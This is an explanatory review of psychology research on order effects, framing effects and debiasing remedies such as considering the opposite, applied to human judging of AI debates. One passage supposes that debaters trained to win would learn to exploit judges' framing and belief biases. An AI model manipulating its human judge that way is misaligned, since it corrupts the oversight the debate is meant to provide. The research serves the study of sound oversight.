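# Debiasing order and framing effects in judgment: considering the opposite, accountability and related remedies, and their use in judging AI debates

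## Order effects, framing effects and what it means to correct them

An order effect is a change in someone's judgment caused only by the sequence in which the same material is presented. A framing effect is a change caused only by describing the same options in different words. Psychologists have run experiments on order effects since at least the 1940s and on framing effects since about 1980, and they have also looked for ways to reduce them. Any intervention meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment is called debiasing. Debiasing techniques range from a single sentence of instructions to changes in the judge's situation, such as telling the judge that they will have to justify the verdict to somebody.

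The standard example of an order effect comes from Asch (1946), *Forming Impressions of Personality*. Asch read college students a list of six adjectives, told them that the words belonged to one person, and asked them to describe that person. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a "problem", someone whose serious difficulties got in the way of real abilities. Students also tended to treat the middle words, "impulsive" and "critical", as strengths when the list began with "intelligent" and as weaknesses when it began with "envious". Asch proposed that listeners formed an impression from the first words and interpreted the later words to fit it.

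This is known in psychology as primacy, where the earliest material gets too much weight. Asch also read both orders to 24 new students, and 14 said their impression had changed. Some of the other ten said they had waited until the end of the list to form an impression. Asch's groups were small, and later work has found a somewhat smaller effect. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry *Forming impressions of personality*, Sullivan repeated and extended the work in 2018 and found a small primacy effect.

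People can also give too much weight to the latest material, which is called recency, and studies of mock trials have found both primacy and recency. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. Participants who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution went last, and at 0.48 when the defence did. Participants who judged only after each complete set of four showed no significant difference. The effect therefore depended on how often participants were asked for a judgment, so there may be no single order bias to correct. A remedy aimed at first impressions could have no effect on judges who favour whatever they heard last, or could make their judgments worse.

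The usual argument that order should not matter comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. According to Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, research on updating over time has mostly concentrated on this implication of the rule. Suppose a juror starts with even odds of guilt. The prosecution's evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so it multiplies the odds by four. The defence's evidence is twice as likely if the defendant is innocent, so it halves them. The juror ends at two to one whichever side goes first, because multiplication gives the same answer in either order.

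The classic framing experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. For 152 of them, the sure programme meant that "200 people will be saved", while the gamble offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read the same two options described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme "400 people will die", while the gamble offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the sure programme.

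Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain.

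This effect has replicated well, though usually at a smaller size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that it appeared in a survey of more than 100,000 people across 49 countries. An earlier analysis pooled more than 40 studies with problems of this kind and found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss, a difference of 22 points. The review also describes an experiment in which the framing effect disappeared when the sure option stated both outcomes, 200 saved and 400 dead. It is not clear whether this happened because the option was worded both ways or because it gave the second number.

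### Debates without an answer key

These findings bear on a proposal for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Each debater answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, either a human or a model trained to predict human verdicts, decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters are trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

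The judge in that example has good reason to change sides with each statement, because each one brings a new fact. Irving and colleagues say the method is failing if the judge still changes sides with every statement at the end of the debate, and they suggest checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. That check should be used with some caution, since asking after every item brought out recency in Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors.

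Debate experiments such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) have scored judges on questions with known answers, so researchers can count the wrong verdicts that result when a judge leans towards the last speaker. Questions of value or strategy, such as whether a hospital should spend its last funds on screening or treatment, have no known answer. Any single verdict looks about as reasonable as its opposite, and researchers can detect the bias only by comparing judges who received the same material in different forms.

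Training could make this worse. Debaters learn whatever wins, so if a change of wording moves the judge by 20 points, they will learn to use it. Irving and colleagues expect something similar with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They think well-trained debaters would probably try to influence this bias, which would help if it is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise. They also grant that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a hidden photograph and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

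### How to test a remedy

To measure an order effect, researchers split judges at random into two groups and give them the same material in opposite orders. The difference between the two groups' verdicts is the order gap. Testing a remedy takes four groups, because researchers also need to know how large the gap would have been without the remedy. The invented figures below give the share of judges who favour side A over side B in a debate.

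| | Side A speaks first | Side A speaks second | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| With the remedy | 56% | 52% | 4 points |

Speaking first gives side A a 12-point advantage without the remedy and a 4-point advantage with it, so the remedy removes 8 points. The bottom row alone would not be evidence that the remedy works, since these judges might have had a small gap anyway. The untreated judges should also spend about as long on the task as the treated ones, because otherwise extra time alone might explain the 8-point reduction.

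Sampling noise is a bigger problem than it looks, because the evidence that the remedy worked is the difference between the two gaps, which is noisier than either gap alone. With 400 judges in each of the four groups, each gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 12-point gap is statistically significant and the 4-point gap is not. The difference between them, however, is 8 points with a standard error of about 5, and a useless remedy would show a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. With 1,000 judges per group, the standard error falls to about 3 and an 8-point difference is statistically significant. For comparison, Asch's groups had 34 and 24 people.

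A plausible remedy can fail to correct an order effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which people still gave too much weight to the latest evidence after training meant to help them understand the task.

### Invariant and wrong

A smaller order gap means that verdicts have become more invariant, that is, they depend less on sequence, but not necessarily that they have become better. A judge who always votes for the longer speech has no order gap, and neither does a judge who tosses a coin, once there are enough verdicts to average over.

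Suppose that, in the invented example, side B is right. Without a remedy, 40% of judges answer correctly in one order and 52% in the other, an average of 46%. A remedy that raised support for side A to 70% in both orders would eliminate the gap but cut accuracy to 30%. Another that lowered support for side A to 30% in one order and 18% in the other would leave the gap at 12 points but raise average accuracy to 76%. Without an answer key, researchers would see only the gaps and would choose the first remedy.

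Immunity to a bias can be a sign of impairment. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patient who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it through surgery 40 years later. Because he has trouble seeing depth, he is not fooled by a well-known illusion in which two identical drawn tabletops appear to have different shapes. Most people are fooled because their visual system reads depth into flat pictures, a habit that helps them when they look at real tables.

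Another target is consistency within one person, which means that the same judge sees both versions and gives the same answer to each. An order gap between groups is a net figure, so it can hide many individual changes. A 12-point gap could mean that 12% of people would change sides with the order, or that 30% would change one way and 18% the other. When McKenzie and colleagues showed people both wordings of a slightly modified disease problem, 71% chose the sure option when it was worded as lives saved and 55% when it was worded as deaths. The net shift was 16 points, but about 20% of participants individually showed a framing effect, so a few must have switched against the trend. People can also be consistent only because they remember their first answer and repeat it, in which case both answers still depend on which version came first.

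### When the difference is not an error

The discussion so far has treated these differences as errors. For framing, the reason is description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this principle applies only under two conditions, and that both often fail.

One condition is that the two descriptions carry the same information. Logically, a cup that is half full is also half empty. But people are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about the cup's past from the phrase. Similarly, a doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, rather than that 15% die, gives some evidence that survival is high compared with other treatments, so a patient who responds to the difference is using real information. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments,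 just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words.

The other condition is that the chooser has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or values them exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price in mind. Or their values may conflict, as with Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If neither option is better by the chooser's own values, a chooser who picks different options under different descriptions has not made a wrong choice either time.

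The information argument does not yet excuse the framing effect in the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Both programmes are described in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, and nobody has shown how people could infer from those terms that one programme is better. The argument from incomplete preferences does apply, but it offers little reassurance to anyone running a debate. If the judge's values leave the question open, a verdict that depends on wording is permissible but settles very little, and whoever relies on it would want to know that.

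Many differently worded descriptions are not equivalent. Kühberger separates equivalency framing, as in the disease problem, from emphasis framing, which highlights different aspects of an issue. Government help for the poor can be presented as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem, and description invariance does not require a judge to react the same way to both. Debaters will use emphasis framing constantly, and much of it is ordinary argument. The clue in the doctor's wording, however, is mostly lost in a debate. A neutral speaker's choice of "85% survive" is informative because that speaker might have said something else, whereas an advocate for the treatment would have said it anyway.

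The order of cases can also influence a judgment legitimately. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) respond to the argument that philosophical intuitions are unreliable because the order of thought experiments sways them. They distinguish genuine order effects from what they call updating effects, and hold that an updating effect is not in itself a reason to distrust a judgment. An earlier case may teach the judge something relevant to the next one, and we should then expect it to affect the later judgment.

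Order effects are harder to isolate in a debate because the second speaker can answer the first. If the debaters argue the question again with the speaking order reversed, they will say different things, so the judges of the two debates will have received different material. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how large the resulting difference can be even when the judge has no order effect. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which saw only the final set of six and so could not tell which had been revealed first. In one version, the honest program won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. To isolate the judge's share of an order gap, researchers have to hold the speeches fixed and change only their sequence, which is awkward when a rebuttal then comes before the claim it rebuts.

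## Asking judges to consider the opposite

One of the best-known remedies for biased judgment is to have people imagine that the evidence, or the answer, had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had already noticed. They tested the remedy in two experiments with a total of 150 participants.

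The first experiment built on a 1979 study of capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. In the 1979 study, 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students rated the quality of each from -8 to 8. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports that supporters gave the pro-deterrence research an average of 1.5 and the anti-deterrence research -1.6, while opponents gave them -2.1 and -0.3. Each group preferred the research that agreed with it, a pattern known as biased assimilation.

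Participants in the 1984 experiment rated mixed evidence. Some received no special instructions, and others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A third group were told to ask themselves, for each piece of research, whether they would have rated it the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair.

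In the second experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing may ask what the stranger enjoys about parties, and even a shy person could give an answer that seems to confirm it. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be unbiased. Lord and colleagues also got people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice.

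The comparison with the fairness instruction helps to rule out the possibility that participants were only giving the experimenters what they seemed to want. A request to be unbiased makes the desired behaviour obvious, so if participants had only been complying, it should have worked at least as well as the instruction to consider the opposite.

### How secure is the original bias?

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of capital punishment. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence research 3.2 points higher in quality than the anti-deterrence research, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower. The differences in 1979 were 3.1 and 1.8 points, so the bias in ratings replicated well.

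The 1979 study is better known for a stronger claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. After reading both pieces of research, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it and opponents said they had become more opposed. Guess and Coppock obtained the same self-reports but reject the conclusion because the original study had no control group. All the participants read the same mixture of evidence, so the study couldn't show what a different mixture would have done.

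Researchers ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned the evidence people saw. About 2,000 people took part in the experiment on gun control, 1,200 in the one on the minimum wage and 700 in the one on capital punishment. People's views generally moved towards the evidence, whichever side they had started on. Among Democrats, for example, a full dose of arguments against raising the minimum wage lowered the wage they wanted by $1.44 an hour. Each report that the death penalty does not deter crime lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale.

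People therefore discount evidence they disagree with, but they still learn from it. Discounting it is sometimes reasonable. A cook whose thermometer shows water boiling at 60 degrees should suspect the thermometer, and someone with good grounds for believing in deterrence has some reason to suspect a flaw in research that contradicts it. A judge who rates both sides' evidence equally after considering the opposite may therefore have corrected a bias or may have ignored relevant knowledge.

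### Why trying to be fair does less

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain how the remedy could work against anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose a researcher asks whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. People first test whether the price could be 40,000 by searching their memory for facts that fit, such as the high price of a Mercedes. Those facts are still fresh when the researcher asks for an exact estimate. Because people rely mainly on what comes to mind easily, their estimate ends up too close to 40,000. Someone who first lists reasons why 40,000 is wrong will also have other facts in mind, such as the price of a small hatchback.

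Similarly, in a debate about whether a hospital should spend its last funds on screening or treatment, a judge who hears the case for screening first may adopt it as a working hypothesis, recall facts that support it, and then listen to the case for treatment with those facts in mind. Asch proposed much the same process for first impressions.

On this account, a judge can try hard to be fair and still fail, because a verdict for screening will seem fair if most of the facts that come to mind favour screening. To correct the verdict directly, the judge would have to know the direction and strength of the bias. Mussweiler and colleagues say that considering the opposite requires less, since judges need only want to be accurate and suspect that something has influenced them. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the direction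 of the bias reduced anchoring.

Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it, also suggests that considering the opposite helps. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, mention that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but that it fell sharply when people wrote down how they would have explained an event that did not happen. Roese and Vohs (2012) likewise conclude that considering alternative causes for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias.

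### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues' own experiments were about overconfidence. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that their chosen answer was right. In the first experiment, which had usable data from 68 people, participants answered ten questions in the normal way and ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Without the lists, average confidence was 72.0% and accuracy was 62.9%, a gap of 9.1 points. With the lists, confidence fell to 69.7% and accuracy rose to 66.9%, narrowing the gap to 2.8 points.

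Everyone did the normal questions first, and the lists took about three minutes per question, so practice or extra effort could have explained the improvement. Koriat and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 200 people. Participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. The figures below show how far average confidence exceeded accuracy.

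| Reasons written | Normal questions | Questions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

None of these reductions is statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues also used a finer measure of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. On that measure, only the people who wrote a contradicting reason improved significantly. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. It also takes effort, so extra effort can't easily explain this pattern.

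Writing one reason of each kind did not reliably help, which is more surprising. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones. They tentatively suggest that even one supporting reason can establish the bias, unless people then search for all the contradicting reasons they can find. People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

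Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) later tested the effect of asking judges for reasons on both sides, in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*. They sent a fictional assault case to Swedish professional judges and lay judges, who are members of the public who sit in court. One witness had recently served a prison sentence for arms trafficking, and the judges had to say how far this damaged his credibility. Some of them first had to give reasons why it would and why it would not.

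Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 79% of those who gave reasons called the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of the others. Among 372 lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%, a slight change in the wrong direction. Zenker and colleagues call the evidence of a benefit for professionals weak, and they found none for lay judges. Most judges gave the conviction little or no weight to begin with, so there may have been little bias to remove. The researchers also excluded anyone who ignored the request for reasons, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

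### Car prices and the direction of the arguments

Mussweiler and colleagues tested their account on 60 car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers) at their workplaces. An experimenter arrived with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, then asked for their estimate. In half of the visits, before asking for the estimate, he said that a friend considered the 2,800 figure too low or the 5,000 figure too high, and asked the expert for arguments against the figure he had given.

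| | After hearing 5,000 marks | After hearing 2,800 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| With counterarguments | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Arguing against the suggested figure removed two-thirds of the gap. The design has the four groups needed to test a remedy, and the reduction is statistically significant (p < 0.04), although each group had only 15 people. Whether the estimates became more accurate depends on which price they are compared with. An independent expert thought a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car, and both averages moved closer to that price. He also thought a dealer would charge 4,500 marks, and compared with that price, the experts who had heard the high figure became less accurate.

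If the counterarguments themselves cause experts to change their estimates, experts who think of more of them should change their estimates more. Experts who heard 5,000 marks tended to give lower estimates when they gave more counterarguments, but the correlation (-0.39) was not significant by the usual two-sided test. Those who heard 2,800 marks showed no reliable relationship. They gave only 1.3 counterarguments on average, compared with 2.7 for the high figure, probably because they found the low price reasonable.

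A second experiment, with 31 students, tested arguments about the event itself rather than against the anchor. The students considered whether Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next German election was above or below an anchor, either 20% or 80%, and then estimated that chance. They also answered a similar question about an opposition politician. Before giving their estimates, some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. But the kind of argument did not significantly change the gap between estimates made after the low anchor and those made after the high one.

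Arguments, then, move judgments toward the conclusion they support. They reduce a bias only if they oppose it, as the arguments in the car study were designed to do. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who wrongly suspects a bias can distort an accurate judgment by correcting for it. Even arguments that do oppose a bias can overcorrect. Students who saw the 80% anchor and argued against the event gave lower estimates than students who saw the 20% anchor and argued for it, but with about ten students in each group, that reversal could easily be chance.

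### Does it have to be the opposite?

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether considering other alternatives would work as well as considering the opposite. They studied explanation bias, in which people who explain how something might happen then consider it more likely. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, and explained why taking risks might go with success, with failure or with neither. They then rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). The average rating was 8.2 among students who explained nothing, 10.1 among those who explained a positive relationship and 5.9 among those who explained a negative one.

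Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. All six possible combinations produced averages between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the average for students who had explained nothing. It made no difference whether the second explanation was for the opposite relationship or for no relationship.

A study of 548 students produced evidence against the retrieval account. The students read about two school football teams and explained a win by one of them. Explaining a second result removed the bias, even when that result was another win for the same team by a different margin. These students still recalled a larger share of facts favouring that team than students who had explained nothing did, yet their predictions were not significantly more favourable to it. They therefore cannot have corrected their predictions simply by recalling a more balanced set of facts. Hirt and Markman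 suggest that explaining a second outcome makes people realise that the result is less predictable than they thought, so they start to imagine further possibilities.

The alternative has to be believable. In a third study, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division in 1993. Fans who explained why the Expos might win gave an average of 69%, compared with 46% among fans who explained nothing. The average was only 45% among fans who also explained why the St. Louis Cardinals might win, and it was the same among fans who chose the second team themselves. But when the second team was the Florida Marlins, a new club that almost everyone expected to finish last, the average was still 64%. A judge who finds one debater's position absurd may therefore gain little from considering it. Asking for a long list of counterarguments can also backfire, because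 people may take the difficulty of finding them as evidence for their original view.

A single instruction might also wear off or fail outside the laboratory. Sellier and colleagues (2019) trained people with computer games that gave them warnings about biases, practice and personal feedback. The training improved decisions in a business case, apparently because trained people were less inclined to seek only evidence that confirmed their first idea. This is encouraging for training in general, but the games combined several techniques, so the result does not show how much considering the opposite would achieve alone.

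### Would it reduce order effects in a debate?

Nobody appears to have tested whether considering the opposite reduces order effects between two opposing arguments. The closest experiment is in *Procedural Debiasing of Primacy Anchoring Effects in Clinical-Like Judgments* (Mumma and Wilson, 1995), where people rated someone's personality from a series of cues. The experiment produced primacy in two ways, with a single cue and with the sequence of cues. In one remedy, participants considered the opposite while sorting the cues by how informative they were. According to the abstract, this corrected the single-cue effect, but taking notes on each cue worked about as well. The abstract reports no such success for the sequence effect, which most resembles a debate.

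Note-taking may have worked because some primacy comes from fading attention. In *Primacy effects in clinical judgments of contingency*, Curley, Young and colleagues (1988) found that medical and nursing trainees gave too much weight to the earliest patient cases, and traced this to inattention to the later ones. A judge who stops listening halfway through the second speech can't recall the arguments they missed, even if they sincerely consider the opposite. The instruction is more likely to help a judge who listened to the second speech but interpreted it in light of the first.

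Hirt and Markman's firefighter study offers a little indirect support. Students who explained a negative relationship and then a positive one gave an average rating of 8.9, and those who explained them in the reverse order gave 8.7, which was not a significant difference. But these students wrote both explanations themselves, and no comparison group received opposing arguments from other people in different orders, so there was no known order effect to remove.

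To reduce order effects, the instruction has to ask judges for reasons against the side they currently favour. In the invented debate used earlier, 60% of judges favoured side A when it spoke first and 48% when it spoke second. Asking every judge for reasons to favour side B might lower these figures to 50% and 38%, which would leave the order gap at 12 points, as the Kohl experiment would lead us to expect. Asking each judge to argue against their current view could work against recency as well as primacy, because a judge swayed by the last speaker would have to go back to the first speaker's case.

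Even then, a smaller gap could be misleading. Suppose that arguing against their own view makes one judge in ten change sides, regardless of which side has the better case. Support for side A becomes 58% when it speaks first and 48.4% when it speaks second, so the gap falls from 12 points to 9.6, although no one understands the debate better. Hirt and Markman checked for a similar problem and did not find it. Their students were as confident after two explanations as after one, and the students' ratings returned to the comparison group's level, which was above the midpoint of the scale. In a debate about values, researchers could ask judges why they changed sides and check whether their reasons refer to arguments the debaters made.

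## Counterarguments from oneself and from an opponent

In a debate, the second speaker presents the opposite case, so the judge does not have to imagine it. Order effects still occur when judges hear both sides, as they did among Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors. Asking judges to think of their own counterarguments as well might therefore help, depending on how well people produce them and how they treat an opponent's arguments.

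### Why ten reasons can do worse than two

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether thinking of ten counterarguments reduces hindsight bias more than thinking of two. The researchers gave 56 students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. These students listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, then estimated the probability of that outcome. A control group estimated one side's chances without learning who won.

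The control group gave an average of 55%. Students who listed two ways gave 45%, and those who had to list ten gave 24%, although they managed only 6.7 ways on average. Schwarz (2007) notes in a review that most theories of judgment would predict the reverse, because people who have more reasons to expect an event should consider it more likely.

In a second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have considered the actual outcome if they hadn't been told who won. This time, one group learned the outcome and listed nothing.

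| Group | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed two ways it could have differed | 54% |
| Knew it, asked for ten ways | 68% |

Asking for ten significantly increased hindsight bias compared with asking for none. Asking for two did not significantly reduce it, so the experiment is stronger evidence that long lists increase the bias than that short lists reduce it.

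Sanna and colleagues propose that the backfire occurs because people consider how hard it was to find reasons, as well as the reasons themselves. On this account, a student who gets stuck after listing six ways the Gurkhas could have won concludes that there cannot be many, or they would be easier to find. Students did rate the longer list as harder to produce, with a median difficulty of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for the shorter list.

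Better support comes from experiments that change how people interpret the difficulty. In one described by Sanna and colleagues, people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty on distracting music. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased the bias, unless participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

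Difficulty in thinking of reasons for a position is sometimes evidence against it. If an experienced hospital manager cannot think of a third reason to fund screening, there may not be one. When a judge who knows little about hospitals has the same difficulty, it mostly reflects their own ignorance, and they would be wrong to count it against screening.

The backfire does not affect everyone. Walter and Cohen, in *When less is more and more is less*, asked people to list counterarguments to a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide, which is similar to what a judge does in a debate about values. Among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, the results fitted the usual prediction that more counterarguing makes a message less persuasive.

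### What an opponent adds

People often fail to supply the other side of a dispute even when they know it is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked students to predict how many of 20 jurors would vote for the plaintiff in several legal cases. The students knew the jurors had received both sides' arguments. In one experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who heard only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who heard both predicted 9.9.

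In an earlier experiment, students all read the same summary, then read written arguments from one side or both. The arguments added no facts. Students who read one side could easily have guessed the other side's arguments, yet they still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than students who read both sides, although their predictions were no more accurate. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, as the two sides in a debate about values often will. Among the 34 students who read both sides, the order of the arguments made no reliable difference, but a moderate order effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

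Brenner and colleagues then tested a simple remedy on 149 students who saw one side of each case. Before making their predictions, half the students rated whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Their predictions differed by 2.7 votes depending on which side they had seen, compared with 7.1 votes among students who did not make the rating. Students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker on average, so the bias seems to have come from not thinking about the other side rather than from thinking poorly of it. The rating also didn't require students to list reasons, so they had no cause to feel that they were running out of them.

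An opponent may also weaken the influence of a judge's prior expectations. In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind asked college students whether a man in a tavern brawl had lawfully defended himself. In Damaska's account (*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, 1975), the students heard 50 brief statements of fact, 25 for each side. In one version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" and each read out one side's facts. In the other, one person read out all 50, still grouped by side. According to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the research, half of the students had first heard a series of cases in which the same kind of act was usually unlawful, which led them to expect guilt.

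Students who did not expect guilt reached similar verdicts whether one person or two presented the case. Those who expected guilt gave significantly more guilty verdicts when one person presented everything. The facts were the same, so the benefit of two presenters cannot have come from extra information. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what advocates say because they expect them to be one-sided, but listen less critically to a single presenter who seems balanced.

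The experiment also produced a recency effect, so having two opposing speakers does not prevent order effects in general, even if it protects judges from their own expectations. Damaska adds that nobody knew the right verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been correct. He also objects that the students heard settled facts rather than witnesses, which made the task closer to hearing closing arguments than to sitting through a trial. This difference makes the experiment weaker evidence about courts but more relevant to debate.

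### Does the opponent have to mean it?

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the option a group prefers. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes two experiments in which Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. In the first, participants who all favoured a low award for an injury claim discussed it by computer in groups of four. The comments they saw from the other members were scripted. In some groups, one of these members argued for a high award, and participants believed either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it.

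The arguments were identical, but participants who faced a sincere dissenter afterwards listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position.

In the second experiment, by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), groups discussed a management problem and then listed possible solutions. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the arguments she was making, some knew that she disagreed, and some did not know her view. None of these devil's advocates significantly increased the number or quality of solutions, but a sincere dissenter who typed the same comments led people to think of more solutions. Apparently, the experimenter's asking someone to play devil's advocate was enough to remove the benefit, even when everyone knew that she believed what she was saying.

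In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others did not, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favourite option. But people who really disagree may also raise different arguments than a devil's advocate would, so this experiment does not isolate sincerity as well as Nemeth's scripts do.

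Assigned opposition still seems better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Assigned opposition may also help when there is already real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that the tendency to keep putting money into a losing project fell in groups that had both kinds of dissent. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they don't show whether sincere dissent would have led to better verdicts.

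### One's own argument under another name

People may also judge an argument differently depending on whether they think it is their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answers and explanations as another person's, and told them they had originally given a different answer.

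Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed that the argument was their own. Of the rest, 56% rejected it. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent.

The share of correct answers in this group also rose from 41% to 62%, but the study's design could explain most of that increase. The researchers had attributed the correct answer to everyone who had answered incorrectly, so participants who simply kept the answer attributed to them would have been right 59% of the time.

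A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether writing an argument makes people notice their mistakes. Participants gave a quick answer to each problem, wrote an argument for it and could then change their answer. On one problem, the researchers later presented participants' own arguments as another person's. Before this switch, participants had changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones on that problem, which is not a significant difference. After it, those who didn't notice that the argument was their own rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

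After the switch, participants thought the argument was someone else's, and it also contradicted what they believed was their own answer. Trouche and colleagues note that people generally examine arguments more closely when they disagree with the conclusion. If disagreement matters rather than who made the argument, a judge who favours side A will examine side B's arguments carefully and accept side A's too easily, although both come from someone else.

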